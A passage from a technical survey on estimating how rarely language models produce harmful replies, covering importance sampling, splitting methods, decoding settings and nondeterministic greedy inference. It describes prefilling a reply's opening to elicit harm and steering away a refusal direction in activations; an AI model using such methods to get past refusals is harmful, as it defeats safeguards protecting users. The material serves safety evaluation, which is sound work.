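The bound can also matter if someone can make the improbable part of the reply happen. Suppose an opening token has probability 10⁻¹², and one in a hundred replies that begin with it is harmful. Those replies add only 10⁻¹⁴ to the probability of harm. But a user who can write the start of the reply, as anyone running an open-weight model can, would get a harmful reply about once in a hundred attempts. If a harmful reply instead has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ because 46 of its tokens each have a probability of about 0.5, supplying the first of them only doubles the chance of getting that reply. A tester who finds an improbable harmful reply should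 therefore check which of its tokens make it improbable.

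## Can reweighted sampling reach events that plain sampling misses?

A search that adds up the probabilities of harmful replies gives a tiny lower bound when the harm can be worded in many ways, and plain sampling finds nothing when the harm is rare. Importance sampling can help with both problems. The tester samples replies from an altered model that is harmful more often, then corrects for the alteration using each reply's probability under both models.

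### How the correction works

Let P(r) be the probability of reply r under the original model and Q(r) its probability under the altered one. Let h(r) be 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(r) leaves the harm probability unchanged:

p = Σ P(r) × h(r) = Σ Q(r) × [P(r) / Q(r)] × h(r)

The second sum is an average over replies from the altered model, where each harmful reply counts as its weight, P(r) / Q(r), and each harmless reply counts as zero. To estimate it, the tester draws n replies from the altered model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals p on average, provided the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

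Suppose an altered version of the toy model opens with "Sure" half the time, "Well" 45 percent of the time and "No" 5 percent of the time. The probabilities of the second token stay the same.

| Harmful reply | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure yes | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Well yes | 0.0009 | 0.0045 | 0.2 |

About a quarter of the altered model's replies are harmful, compared with one in 170 from the original. The reweighted average is 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.0045 × 0.2 = 0.0059, which matches the original model's harm probability. With 1,000 replies, the standard error is 8 percent of the true value, compared with 41 percent for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 24 times as many replies to be as precise.

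### An altered model with a blind spot

Suppose the altered model still outputs "Sure" half the time but outputs "Well" only once in 10,000 replies. "Well yes" then has a probability of one in a million and a weight of 900. A tester who draws 1,000 replies has a 99.9 percent chance of not seeing it. The estimate is then about 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, which leaves out 15 percent of the harm. In the remaining 0.1 percent of tests, a single "Well yes" adds 900 / 1,000 = 0.9, and the estimate is about 0.905. The average over all tests is still 0.0059, so the estimate is unbiased, but nearly every tester gets a value that is too low.

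If the altered model neglected "Sure" instead, nearly every tester would get about 0.0009 and miss 85 percent of the harm.

The blind spot also makes the test look more precise than it is. In a typical run, every harmful reply is "Sure yes" and has the same weight, so the usual 95 percent interval is about 0.0045 to 0.0055. That interval is narrower than the one from the first altered model, and it excludes the true value.

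Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error in a formula:

variance = (p² / n) × [(1 − q) / q + D / q]

Here q is the altered model's harm probability. D measures how much the altered model's mix of harmful replies differs from the original model's, and is zero if the proportions are the same. For the first altered model, the two terms in the brackets are 2.9 and 4.1. For the model with the blind spot, they are 3.0 and about 23,000, so sampling from it is 138 times less efficient than plain sampling. The tester can measure q easily, but D depends mostly on replies that the altered model hardly ever writes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out that estimates of D are therefore least reliable when the blind spot is worst.

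Averaging the weights of all the replies, including the harmless ones, provides a partial check. The true average is always 1. In the example, the sample average would usually be near 0.91, because replies that begin with "Well" are missing. This shows that about 9 percent of the original distribution is missing, but not whether that part is harmful. A missing share of one in a million would be far too small to notice.

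### Steering a model towards harmful replies

For a real model, the altered version has to be harmful more often while still wording its harmful replies much as the original would. Angell and colleagues build one in three steps:

1. **Steering.** They compute a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. While the altered model writes, the program removes some or all of the activations' component along this direction, which weakens the tendency to refuse.
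2. **Mixing.** At each token, the program averages the steered model's probabilities with the original's, giving the original a share α. Any token the original could choose then remains possible.
3. **Switching.** After a set number of tokens, the original model takes over and finishes the reply.

Switching keeps the weights from growing too large. A reply's weight is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the models can multiply into a very large weight over hundreds of tokens. After the switch, both models give the same probabilities, so every later factor is 1. Likewise, the altered toy models change only the first token, so the weight of "Sure yes" is 0.01 / 0.5.

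The tester has to choose the strength of the steering, the share α and the switching point. In theory, the best altered model would write only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original. For the toy model, that means "Sure yes" 85 percent of the time and "Well yes" 15 percent. Every weight would then be 0.0059, and one draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this model without already knowing the answer, so Angell and colleagues look for the closest available settings with the cross-entropy method. They draw replies under randomly chosen settings and score each candidate setting by

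−(1/k) × Σ weight × h(r) × log Q(r)

where k is the number of replies and Q is the altered model with the candidate settings. The lowest score wins. It goes to settings that give high probability to the harmful replies that matter most under the original model. Trying another setting requires no new replies, only one forward pass for each existing one. However, harmless replies contribute nothing to the score, so the method can't correct for a kind of harm that never appeared in the trial replies.

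Angell and colleagues tuned the settings on 10 percent of their 313 requests and used the same settings for every request.

### How accurate are the estimates?

To test the method, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 reweighted replies with the share of harmful replies among 10,000 plain ones. The two agreed closely in most cases across the five models. They report that reweighting needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies for the same accuracy, and that 500 replies are enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 plain replies have a 95 percent chance of including no harmful ones.

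They also measured how often two models flattered users or invented facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each behaviour. Reweighting was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The method probably reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of replies needed. Mixing requires computing both models' probabilities at every token before the switch, and tuning takes additional computation. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider can't use it through a chat window.

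This comparison could not check estimates far below 10⁻⁴, because the lowest nonzero estimate that 10,000 plain replies can give is 10⁻⁴. It also excludes requests with no harmful plain replies, which distorts the results near that limit. A request with a true harm probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 90 percent chance of being excluded. If it is included, the plain estimate is at least ten times too high, so a perfect reweighted estimate would look at least ten times too low.

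Some published estimates are much smaller still. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The Phi-4 estimate might be accurate, or it might include only a small part of the true probability. The zero means only that none of the sampled replies was harmful.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested a different kind of altered model on events whose probabilities they could determine independently. One such event is a certain token appearing anywhere in a reply. For each ordinary reply they draw, they add up the probability that the token comes next at each position until it first appears, rather than checking whether the reply contains it. The average of these sums is the probability of the event. In the toy model, a reply that opens with "Sure" would contribute 0.5 whether or not the next token is "yes".

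Combining sampling with calculation gave a standard error of 0.74 percent of the estimate for the rarest events in 50-token replies from GPT-2 Small. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10 percent by counting would take about 10¹¹ replies. The combined method works only when the judge checks for a single token, so it can't be used with a judge that needs the whole reply.

With these reference values, they tested a method that retrains the model's weights to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's token probabilities. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for training. With 128 replies per estimate from GPT-2, about 95 percent of the estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value, which is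 accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million. Unlike harmful advice, though, these events gave the training an unusually clear target, a single token whose probability it could raise directly.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Another approach reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. If each event in the chain can happen only when the one before it has happened, then

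P(rare event) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

An event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous step has been reached. With 1,000 independent samples at each step, 6,000 in total, the standard error is about 23 percent of the true value. Plain sampling needs about 19 million replies for the same precision. It is hard to define steps that lead towards harm and to draw samples that have already reached each one. Parulekar and Liu (2026) use such a chain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* for harm that depends on which prompt arrives, not on which reply the model draws.

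*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method from molecular simulation to replies to a single prompt. The program writes many replies in parallel and sorts the unfinished replies into groups every few tokens. It then copies replies in small groups and drops replies from large ones until the groups are about the same size. The resulting replies in each group share the group's original probability equally.

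In the toy model, 1,000 replies would typically include 900 that open with "No", 90 with "Well" and 10 with "Sure". The program would replace these with about 333 copies of each. Each "Sure" copy carries a probability of 0.01 / 333, or 0.00003. About 167 of these copies continue with "yes", which contributes 0.005. About three of the "Well" copies also continue with "yes", which contributes roughly 0.0009.

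Every token still comes from the original model. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but well-chosen groups make it more precise. Liu and colleagues first group replies with similar activations, because the judge's score for the first few words poorly predicts how a reply will end. They later switch to grouping by the judge's score.

Splitting helps most when harm develops gradually. It can't make the first step towards harm more common, because it can copy a "Sure" only after the original model has written one. In the toy example, it reduces the standard error only from 41 to about 28 percent of the true value. It would help even less with the pattern Nazeri and colleagues found, where one very improbable opening token leads to harm, because there is no intermediate step.

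### A comparison on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the steering method of Angell and colleagues and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) adapted to language models. The twisted method also copies and drops unfinished replies, but it uses a trained function to estimate how likely each one is to end in harm. For the toy model, an ideal function would give 0 for "No", 0.01 for "Well" and 0.5 for "Sure". In an earlier 2026 paper, Liu and three of the same co-authors proposed an adaptive multilevel version of the twisted method.

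In one test, a small model trained on children's stories continued a prompt, and a classifier labelled each result toxic or not. The probability of a toxic story, estimated from about a million plain samples, was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method then used 14,336 samples per run. The first row of the table shows the calculated result for plain sampling with the same number of samples.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
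|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% |
| Importance sampling with steering | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% |
| Splitting by score only | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% |
| Splitting by activations, then score | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% |

All four methods nearly always detected that toxic stories were possible, while plain sampling usually would have missed this. But only the last one gave estimates that varied less between runs than plain sampling's. When the standard deviation is two or three times the average, most estimates are probably too low and a few are far too high.

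The averages do not establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that their best versions outperform the other methods. The reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories, so it could easily be off by a quarter, and the steering method's average is within the error expected from 40 runs.

A second test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 replies per run. For a disinformation request, 2.59 percent of the original model's replies were harmful. The average estimate of this rate was 2.23 percent with splitting and 1.79 percent with the steering method. But only 2.34 percent of the steered model's own replies were harmful. Steering had not made harm more common, so the result is weak evidence of how the method performs when it works as intended.

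Splitting showed its clearest advantage when the definition of harm changed after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the replies they already had. The best splitting estimates were within about 2 percent of the new value, while those from the steering and twisted methods were about 60 percent too low. Those methods had sampled mainly the most toxic stories and too few of the milder ones that now counted as harmful.

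### Moving towards the tail by small edits

Dorman and colleagues also approach rare replies gradually, but they edit finished replies. Their program cuts a reply at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result based on a score. It increases the preference for extreme scores in ten stages, then combines the samples from all stages and corrects for the preference.

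Dorman and colleagues tested reweighted sampling on 100-token continuations of a single story prompt by an 8-million-parameter model. The scores measured how hard the text was to read and how probable it was under the model, not whether it was harmful. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could reach. But in the extreme tail, doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates by nearly their full value. The researchers think those estimates are probably within an order of magnitude of the true values.

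Small edits can also fail to find harmful replies that look very different from ordinary ones. Yang, Mittal and colleagues tried this method on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, and it never produced any of them.

### What can a reweighted estimate guarantee?

An unbiased estimate that cannot be negative always gives a lower bound, by a result called Markov's inequality. Such an estimate, X, can exceed 20 times the true probability p in at most 5 percent of tests. If it did so more often, those tests alone would push the average above p, and no negative values could bring it back down. Therefore

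p ≥ 0.05 × X, with 95 percent confidence

This holds even if the altered model has a severe blind spot, but only if the tester chooses the altered model before drawing the replies used in the estimate. It applies to importance sampling and to the splitting method of Liu and colleagues, but not to the editing method of Dorman and colleagues, whose estimates become exact only as the runs get longer.

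An estimate of 10⁻⁴ from 500 reweighted replies thus gives a lower bound of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Adding up the original probabilities of the harmful replies in that sample would give a sound bound, but it would be at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ if each reply has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁶. Accepting a 5 percent error rate can therefore raise the lower bound by a factor of 100 million when harm can be worded in many ways. The sound bound is better for the toy model, because a single "Sure yes" gives a lower bound of 0.005, while Markov's inequality gives only 0.0003 from an estimate of 0.0059.

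A tester can reduce the factor of 20 by dividing the replies into five equal batches. The chance that all five estimates exceed 1.82 times the true value is at most 1 / 1.82⁵, or 5 percent. The lowest of the five estimates, multiplied by 0.55, is therefore also a 95 percent lower bound. But if any batch contains no harmful replies, this bound is zero.

There is no comparable upper bound. A second original model could always continue "Well" with "yes", which would make its harm probability 0.095 instead of 0.0059. If the tester samples from the altered model that produces "Well" once in 10,000 replies, "Well" never appears in 90 percent of tests with 1,000 replies, and the tester estimates about 0.005 for either original model.

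Reweighted sampling can give an upper bound if the weights are limited. If no weight can exceed M, the altered model's harm probability is at least p / M, so n harmless replies put p below about 3M / n with 95 percent confidence. The method of Angell and colleagues limits the weights because mixing keeps each factor at or below 1/α and switching stops the factors from accumulating. But with α = 0.5 and a switch after ten tokens, M is 1,024, and 1,000 harmless replies give an upper bound of about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

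Mixing whole replies instead of tokens gives a much lower limit M on the weights. If the program tosses a coin to decide which model writes each reply, no weight can exceed 2, and 1,000 harmless replies give an upper bound of 0.006 on the probability of a harmful reply, compared with 0.003 from plain sampling. Because the average weight is always 1, M can't be lower than 1, so this kind of bound can't be lower than the one from plain sampling.

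Reweighted sampling can give a stronger guarantee than plain sampling only if the tester knows that the altered model makes every harmful reply more likely, including those nobody has seen. Without that knowledge, the tester still needs about 3 million harmless replies from the original model to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of harm is below one in a million, even if 1,000 reweighted replies gave an estimate of one in a billion.

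## How do temperature and other decoding settings change what can be certified?

The toy model's harm probability is 0.0059 if the software draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Operators often use other decoding settings, which change those probabilities before the draw. A bound that holds under one setting may therefore be false under another, even though the weights are the same.

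### Formulas for temperature, top-k and top-p

A forward pass produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software divides each score z by a number T, called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities:

P_T(x) = e^(z(x) / T) / Σ e^(z(y) / T)

The sum runs over all tokens y. At temperature 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, P(x). Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

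P_T(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Σ P(y)^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability before rescaling. The toy model's first-token probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.81, 0.0081 and 0.0001, which rescale to about 0.990, 0.0099 and 0.00012. Temperatures below 1 increase the ratios between token probabilities, and temperatures above 1 reduce them. As T approaches zero, the most probable token takes all the probability, so greedy decoding is also called temperature zero.

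Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the kept tokens have a total probability of at least p. Both methods then rescale the tokens they have kept:

P_new(x) = P(x) / (total probability of the kept tokens)

The table applies these settings to the toy model. The truncation rows use temperature 1.

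| Setting | Harm probability |
|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.057 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.0059 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.0008 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.00006 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.0009 |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 |

Top-k with k = 2 removes "Sure", which raises the probability of "Well" to 0.09 / 0.99 = 0.091. One in a hundred replies that start with "Well" continues with "yes", so the harm probability is 0.0009. Top-p with p = 0.95 also removes "Sure", because "No" and "Well" have a combined probability of 0.99. After "Well", it removes "yes" too, because "no" alone has a probability of 0.99.

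If the operator combines settings, the probability of harm can depend on the order in which the software applies them. Suppose the temperature is 2 and p is 0.95. Truncating first removes every harmful reply. Applying the temperature first flattens the probabilities so much that truncation removes no tokens, and the harm probability is 0.057. A claim that lists the two settings without their order could therefore describe either case.

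### Lower temperatures can make harm more likely

In the toy model, harm becomes rarer as the temperature falls because the most probable token is harmless at nearly every step. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a reply is a single token, and the model gives one harmful token a probability of 0.4 and three harmless tokens 0.2 each. A random reply at temperature 1 is more likely to be harmless than harmful. But at temperature 0.5 the harm probability is

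0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) = 0.57

and under greedy decoding it is 1. Top-k with k = 2 raises it to 0.67. The harmless tokens have more probability in total, but they share it, and these settings favour the largest single token. A real prompt could behave this way if the model has many ways to begin a refusal and only one usual way to begin complying.

Temperature can change the probability of harm far more when replies are longer. Suppose a prompt has only one harmful reply, made of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. The harm probability at that temperature is about 0.00003. But each token is the most probable one at its position, so greedy decoding (temperature zero) produces the harmful reply every time. A sound upper bound on the harm probability at temperature 1 therefore does not limit the harm probability at temperature zero.

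Upper bounds carry over to top-p, with a correction. The kept tokens have a total probability of at least p, so rescaling multiplies each token's probability by at most 1/p. The probability of a reply of N tokens grows by a factor of at most 1/pᴺ, and so does the harm probability. With p = 0.95 and replies of up to 16 tokens, the factor is 2.3, so an upper bound of one in a million becomes 2.3 in a million. With 500 tokens, the factor exceeds 100 billion and the bound is useless. Lower bounds don't carry over this way, because truncation may remove the replies that the tester found.

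### What one greedy reply settles

Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one reply if the computation never varies, so the harm probability is either 0 or 1. A tester can determine which by generating the reply once and giving it to the judge. For a 500-token reply, this takes 500 forward passes, while establishing a confidence bound of one in a million by sampling takes 1.5 billion. The result has no sampling error and no unresolved mass.

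However, this result covers only one exact prompt, and a reworded version may lead to a different reply. It also doesn't apply to random sampling, which can produce harmful replies to requests whose greedy replies are harmless, as Angell and colleagues found. For the few prompts whose greedy reply is harmful, everyone who sends one gets that reply, whereas random sampling might produce it only some of the time.

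Greedy decoding can return a harmless reply even when the model's most probable reply is harmful. Suppose a model opens with "Well" with probability 0.6 and then chooses among ten equally likely harmless endings. Otherwise, with probability 0.4, it gives the harmful one-token reply "Yes". Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it starts with "Well" and produces a harmless reply with probability 0.06, much less than the 0.4 probability of "Yes".

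### Searching at lower temperatures

The number of replies a tester must sample for a given confidence bound doesn't depend on the temperature, provided the tester samples at that temperature. But searching the generation tree is much easier at low temperatures, because fewer replies hold most of the probability.

In the artificial model with two options per token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes their probabilities from 0.89 and 0.11 to 0.985 and 0.015. For 32-token replies, a list that covers all but one in a million of the probability then needs 1.1 million replies instead of 1.1 billion. A search can examine them in at most 4.5 million passes, while sampling still needs 96 million passes for a bound that could be wrong. For 500-token replies, the search remains infeasible because there are about 10¹⁷ typical replies.

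A tester also doesn't have to repeat the search for every temperature. Temperature doesn't change the scores from a forward pass, so a program that saves them can recompute both bounds for the explored part of the tree without running the model again. The new bounds are sound, but they may be loose if the explored branches have little total probability at the new temperature.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested how temperature affects BEAVER, their search program, in an earlier set of runs limited to 100 passes per prompt. They used 204 prompts that told the model to continue Rust code and ignore security. A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER proved that the probability of harm was above 10 percent. They also bounded the probability of a correct answer, averaged over 100 mathematics problems.

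| Model | Temperature | Code prompts certified risky | Average passes per code prompt | Bounds on correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68 | 99.6 | 0.343 to 0.356 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 95 | 99.1 | 0.343 to 0.352 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 110 | 90.8 | 0.346 to 0.348 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 86 | 99.7 | 0.404 to 0.426 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.66 | 110 | 99.4 | 0.394 to 0.406 |
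| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.33 | 128 | 95.3 | 0.392 to 0.394 |

For Qwen3-4B, the number of prompts certified as risky rose from 68 to 110 as the temperature fell from 1 to 0.33. The bounds may have become tighter, allowing the program to prove a risk that was already there at temperature 1, or the distribution may have changed so that the insecure code became more likely. Wadhwa and colleagues emphasise the first explanation, but the counts alone cannot distinguish between the two.

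The mathematics results show signs of both. For Qwen3-4B, the interval at temperature 0.33 lies inside the one at temperature 1, so tighter bounds are enough to explain the change. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the distribution must have changed, because the two intervals do not overlap. The average probability of a correct answer was at least 0.404 at temperature 1 and at most 0.394 at 0.33. The average can also stay stable while the probabilities for individual prompts change, since lowering the temperature eventually pushes each one towards 0 or 1.

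The same comparison would work for each code prompt. Suppose the bounds on the probability of harm are 0.30 to 0.35 at temperature 0.33. If the bounds at temperature 1 are 0.05 to 0.60, the risk may have been just as high at that temperature. If they are 0.02 to 0.08, lowering the temperature made harmful output more likely.

The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the same version of the paper gives two different sets of counts at temperature 1. The program certified 89 of the 204 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 103 for Qwen3-30B-A3B in the main results, but the counts were 68 and 86 in the temperature test. With the higher starting counts, the increases would be 21 and 25 prompts instead of 42 for each model. The paper does not explain the difference.

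### Why a lower bound can rise while harm falls

Nazeri and colleagues ran their directed search at five temperatures. The table gives the lower bounds on harm when sampling was limited to the 20 most probable tokens.

| Temperature | Phi-4, explosives | Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | Llama 3.1 8B, explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
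| 0.8 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.6 | 7.2 × 10⁻²² | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.4 | 7.6 × 10⁻³² | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻³³ |

Most of the bounds shrink enormously as the temperature falls, but the bound for the bank robbery request is about 76 times higher at temperature 0.4 than at temperature 1. With only 10 tokens to choose from, Llama 3.1 8B also had a higher bound for explosives at 0.8 than at 1. The zero for Phi-4 means only that the search found nothing, because a token that is possible at one temperature is possible at every temperature above zero.

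These exceptions do not show that harm became more likely. The search may have taken a different path, and the probability of one exact text can rise while the total probability of harm falls. Suppose every reply that begins with a certain token is harmful. This token has a probability of 0.01, and the only alternative has 0.99. One of these harmful replies continues with 50 tokens that each have a probability of 0.7, against a single alternative with 0.3.

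| Temperature | Harm probability | Probability of this one reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At temperature 0.5, the rare opening becomes about 100 times less likely, but the 50 predictable tokens become so much more likely that the probability of the whole text rises. A tester whose search finds only this reply would report a lower bound more than 100 times higher than at temperature 1, although harm has become about 100 times rarer. At temperature 0.2, the drop in the opening's probability outweighs the gain from the predictable tokens. The bounds for the bank robbery request also rise and then fall, but this calculation does not prove that the cause is the same.

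Random replies show the direction of the change better than the search's lower bound does. For a request about Wi-Fi hacking, 10 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were harmful at temperature 1, and none of the 50 to 60 replies at each of the four lower temperatures were. Harmful replies probably did become rarer at the lower temperatures, but the search's lower bound barely changed between temperatures 1 and 0.8.

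### What truncation does and does not remove

Truncation can make a reply impossible, but changing the temperature from one positive value to another cannot. A reply becomes impossible only if truncation removes a token it needs at some step. To prove that the probability of harm is zero, a tester would have to show that this happens for every harmful reply.

Top-k sampling can leave a rare harmful path possible because it keeps the k highest-ranked tokens, however improbable they are. In Nazeri and colleagues' search, the improbable opening token that led to harmful replies always ranked among the ten most probable, so top-k with k = 10 keeps it. Top-p would remove it whenever the tokens ranked above it have a total probability of at least p, so top-p protects better against this pattern.

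A decoding setting that rules out one wording can also leave a close variant possible. For example, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found near-copies of book passages whose exact text top-k had ruled out.

BEAVER uses top-k and top-p only to save work, and still counts the discarded probability as unresolved. Wadhwa and colleagues report that varying p from 0.90 to 1.00 changed the number of risky prompts by at most three out of 204. The search is therefore not very sensitive to the filter, but this result doesn't show how much the risk would change if an operator served the model with top-p, which sets the discarded probability to zero and rescales the rest.

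### Why temperature zero can still give different replies

In practice, greedy decoding often produces more than one reply to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered one harmless question 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies had one continuation and eight had another.

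The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

The same request can produce different results because a server processes it in a batch with other people's requests. For speed, the software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The user can neither see nor control how busy it is. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab rejects this for language models, because repeating a forward pass with exactly the same inputs gives exactly the same result.

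The resulting differences are small, but under greedy decoding even one can change the reply when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the token "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent in one run. In another run with the same prompt, "have" led with 46.65 percent against 46.64 percent. The two replies differed from that token on, as each continued from its own earlier text.

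A single rounding step could produce a shift of three percentage points. The model used BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If two scores in that range differ by one step, the ratio of their probabilities is e^0.125, or 1.13, which matches the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91. Rounding one of the scores the other way would make them equal.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size to measure how often greedy replies change. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the replies to more than 90 percent of a set of mathematics problems differed between combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the replies to only 2.2 percent differed. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because they write long texts with many near-ties between possible next tokens.

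Server load alone can change the wording of many greedy replies. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The wording of the greedy reply changed for 790 problems, but the final answer changed for only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Most changes in wording therefore did not change the judge's verdict.

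### How often does a refusal flip?

Batch conditions matter for safety if they turn a refusal into a harmful reply. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared greedy replies to the same prompts under different batch conditions. In tests of three small models, the automatically assigned safety label changed in 0.51 percent of cases. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed replies and judged that only 17 had really changed in behaviour, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16 percent. The corrected rate is rough because only one person made these judgements.

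In a larger comparison of 15 models, the rate of change, again scored automatically, ranged from zero to 2.39 percent. Across all the models, 159 replies changed from complying to refusing and 81 changed the other way, so batching did not consistently make the models less safe. The models whose wording changed most often also tended to have the most changes in safety labels, so testers can use wording changes as an easy-to-check warning sign.

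Kadadekar also reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before. Of these, 22 changed again with ordinary software, but none changed with software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. This supports Thinking Machines Lab's explanation, at least for three small models on one type of GPU.

A rate of 0.16 percent is small for a benchmark score but large for a claim that harm occurs less than once in a million replies. On an ordinary server, some prompts can still get different replies at temperature zero. The token probabilities from one run don't show how often each reply occurs, because that depends on the server's traffic. A tester can estimate this by sampling, but sending 1,000 copies of a prompt at once may not give independent results, since copies in the same batch may share the same rounding. Repeating the prompt at different times and under different loads would be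 a better test.

### The price of identical replies

Operators can remove this variation by using batch-invariant software, which produces the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. With this software, all 1,000 replies in Thinking Machines Lab's test were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds without the software and 42 seconds with it, after some optimisation.

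Even if the software that computes the sums is reliable, the program that schedules requests and reuses earlier results may pass it different inputs. *Vosti* (2026) points out that this program must behave consistently too.

Making replies reproducible can slow generation considerably. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a reproducible reply. Switching the whole batch to the slower software cut tokens per second by 56 percent. Xin and colleagues measured the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models, and found that each output token took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as with standard settings.

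Newer methods have reduced this slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast routines but fix in advance the few values that would otherwise depend on the batch. Their system takes 4 to 17 percent longer than standard serving when tuned for the expected traffic. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a constant size and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant software. Reproducible greedy replies may therefore soon be fast enough for everyday use.

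Another option is to use 32-bit numbers, which, according to Yuan and colleagues, roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34 percent less memory than full 32-bit operation. With this method, replies to the mathematics problems differed between set-ups in fewer than 3.4 percent of cases. Calculating in 32 bits makes near-ties less likely to flip but doesn't guarantee identical replies.

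### Using a bound on a different system

Replies that can be reproduced on one system may differ on another. Xin and colleagues state that their replies match only when the model, deployment and fixed values are the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a different GPU model, driver version or software library can change the numerical results. A sound bound is therefore certain to hold only for the system that computed the probabilities.

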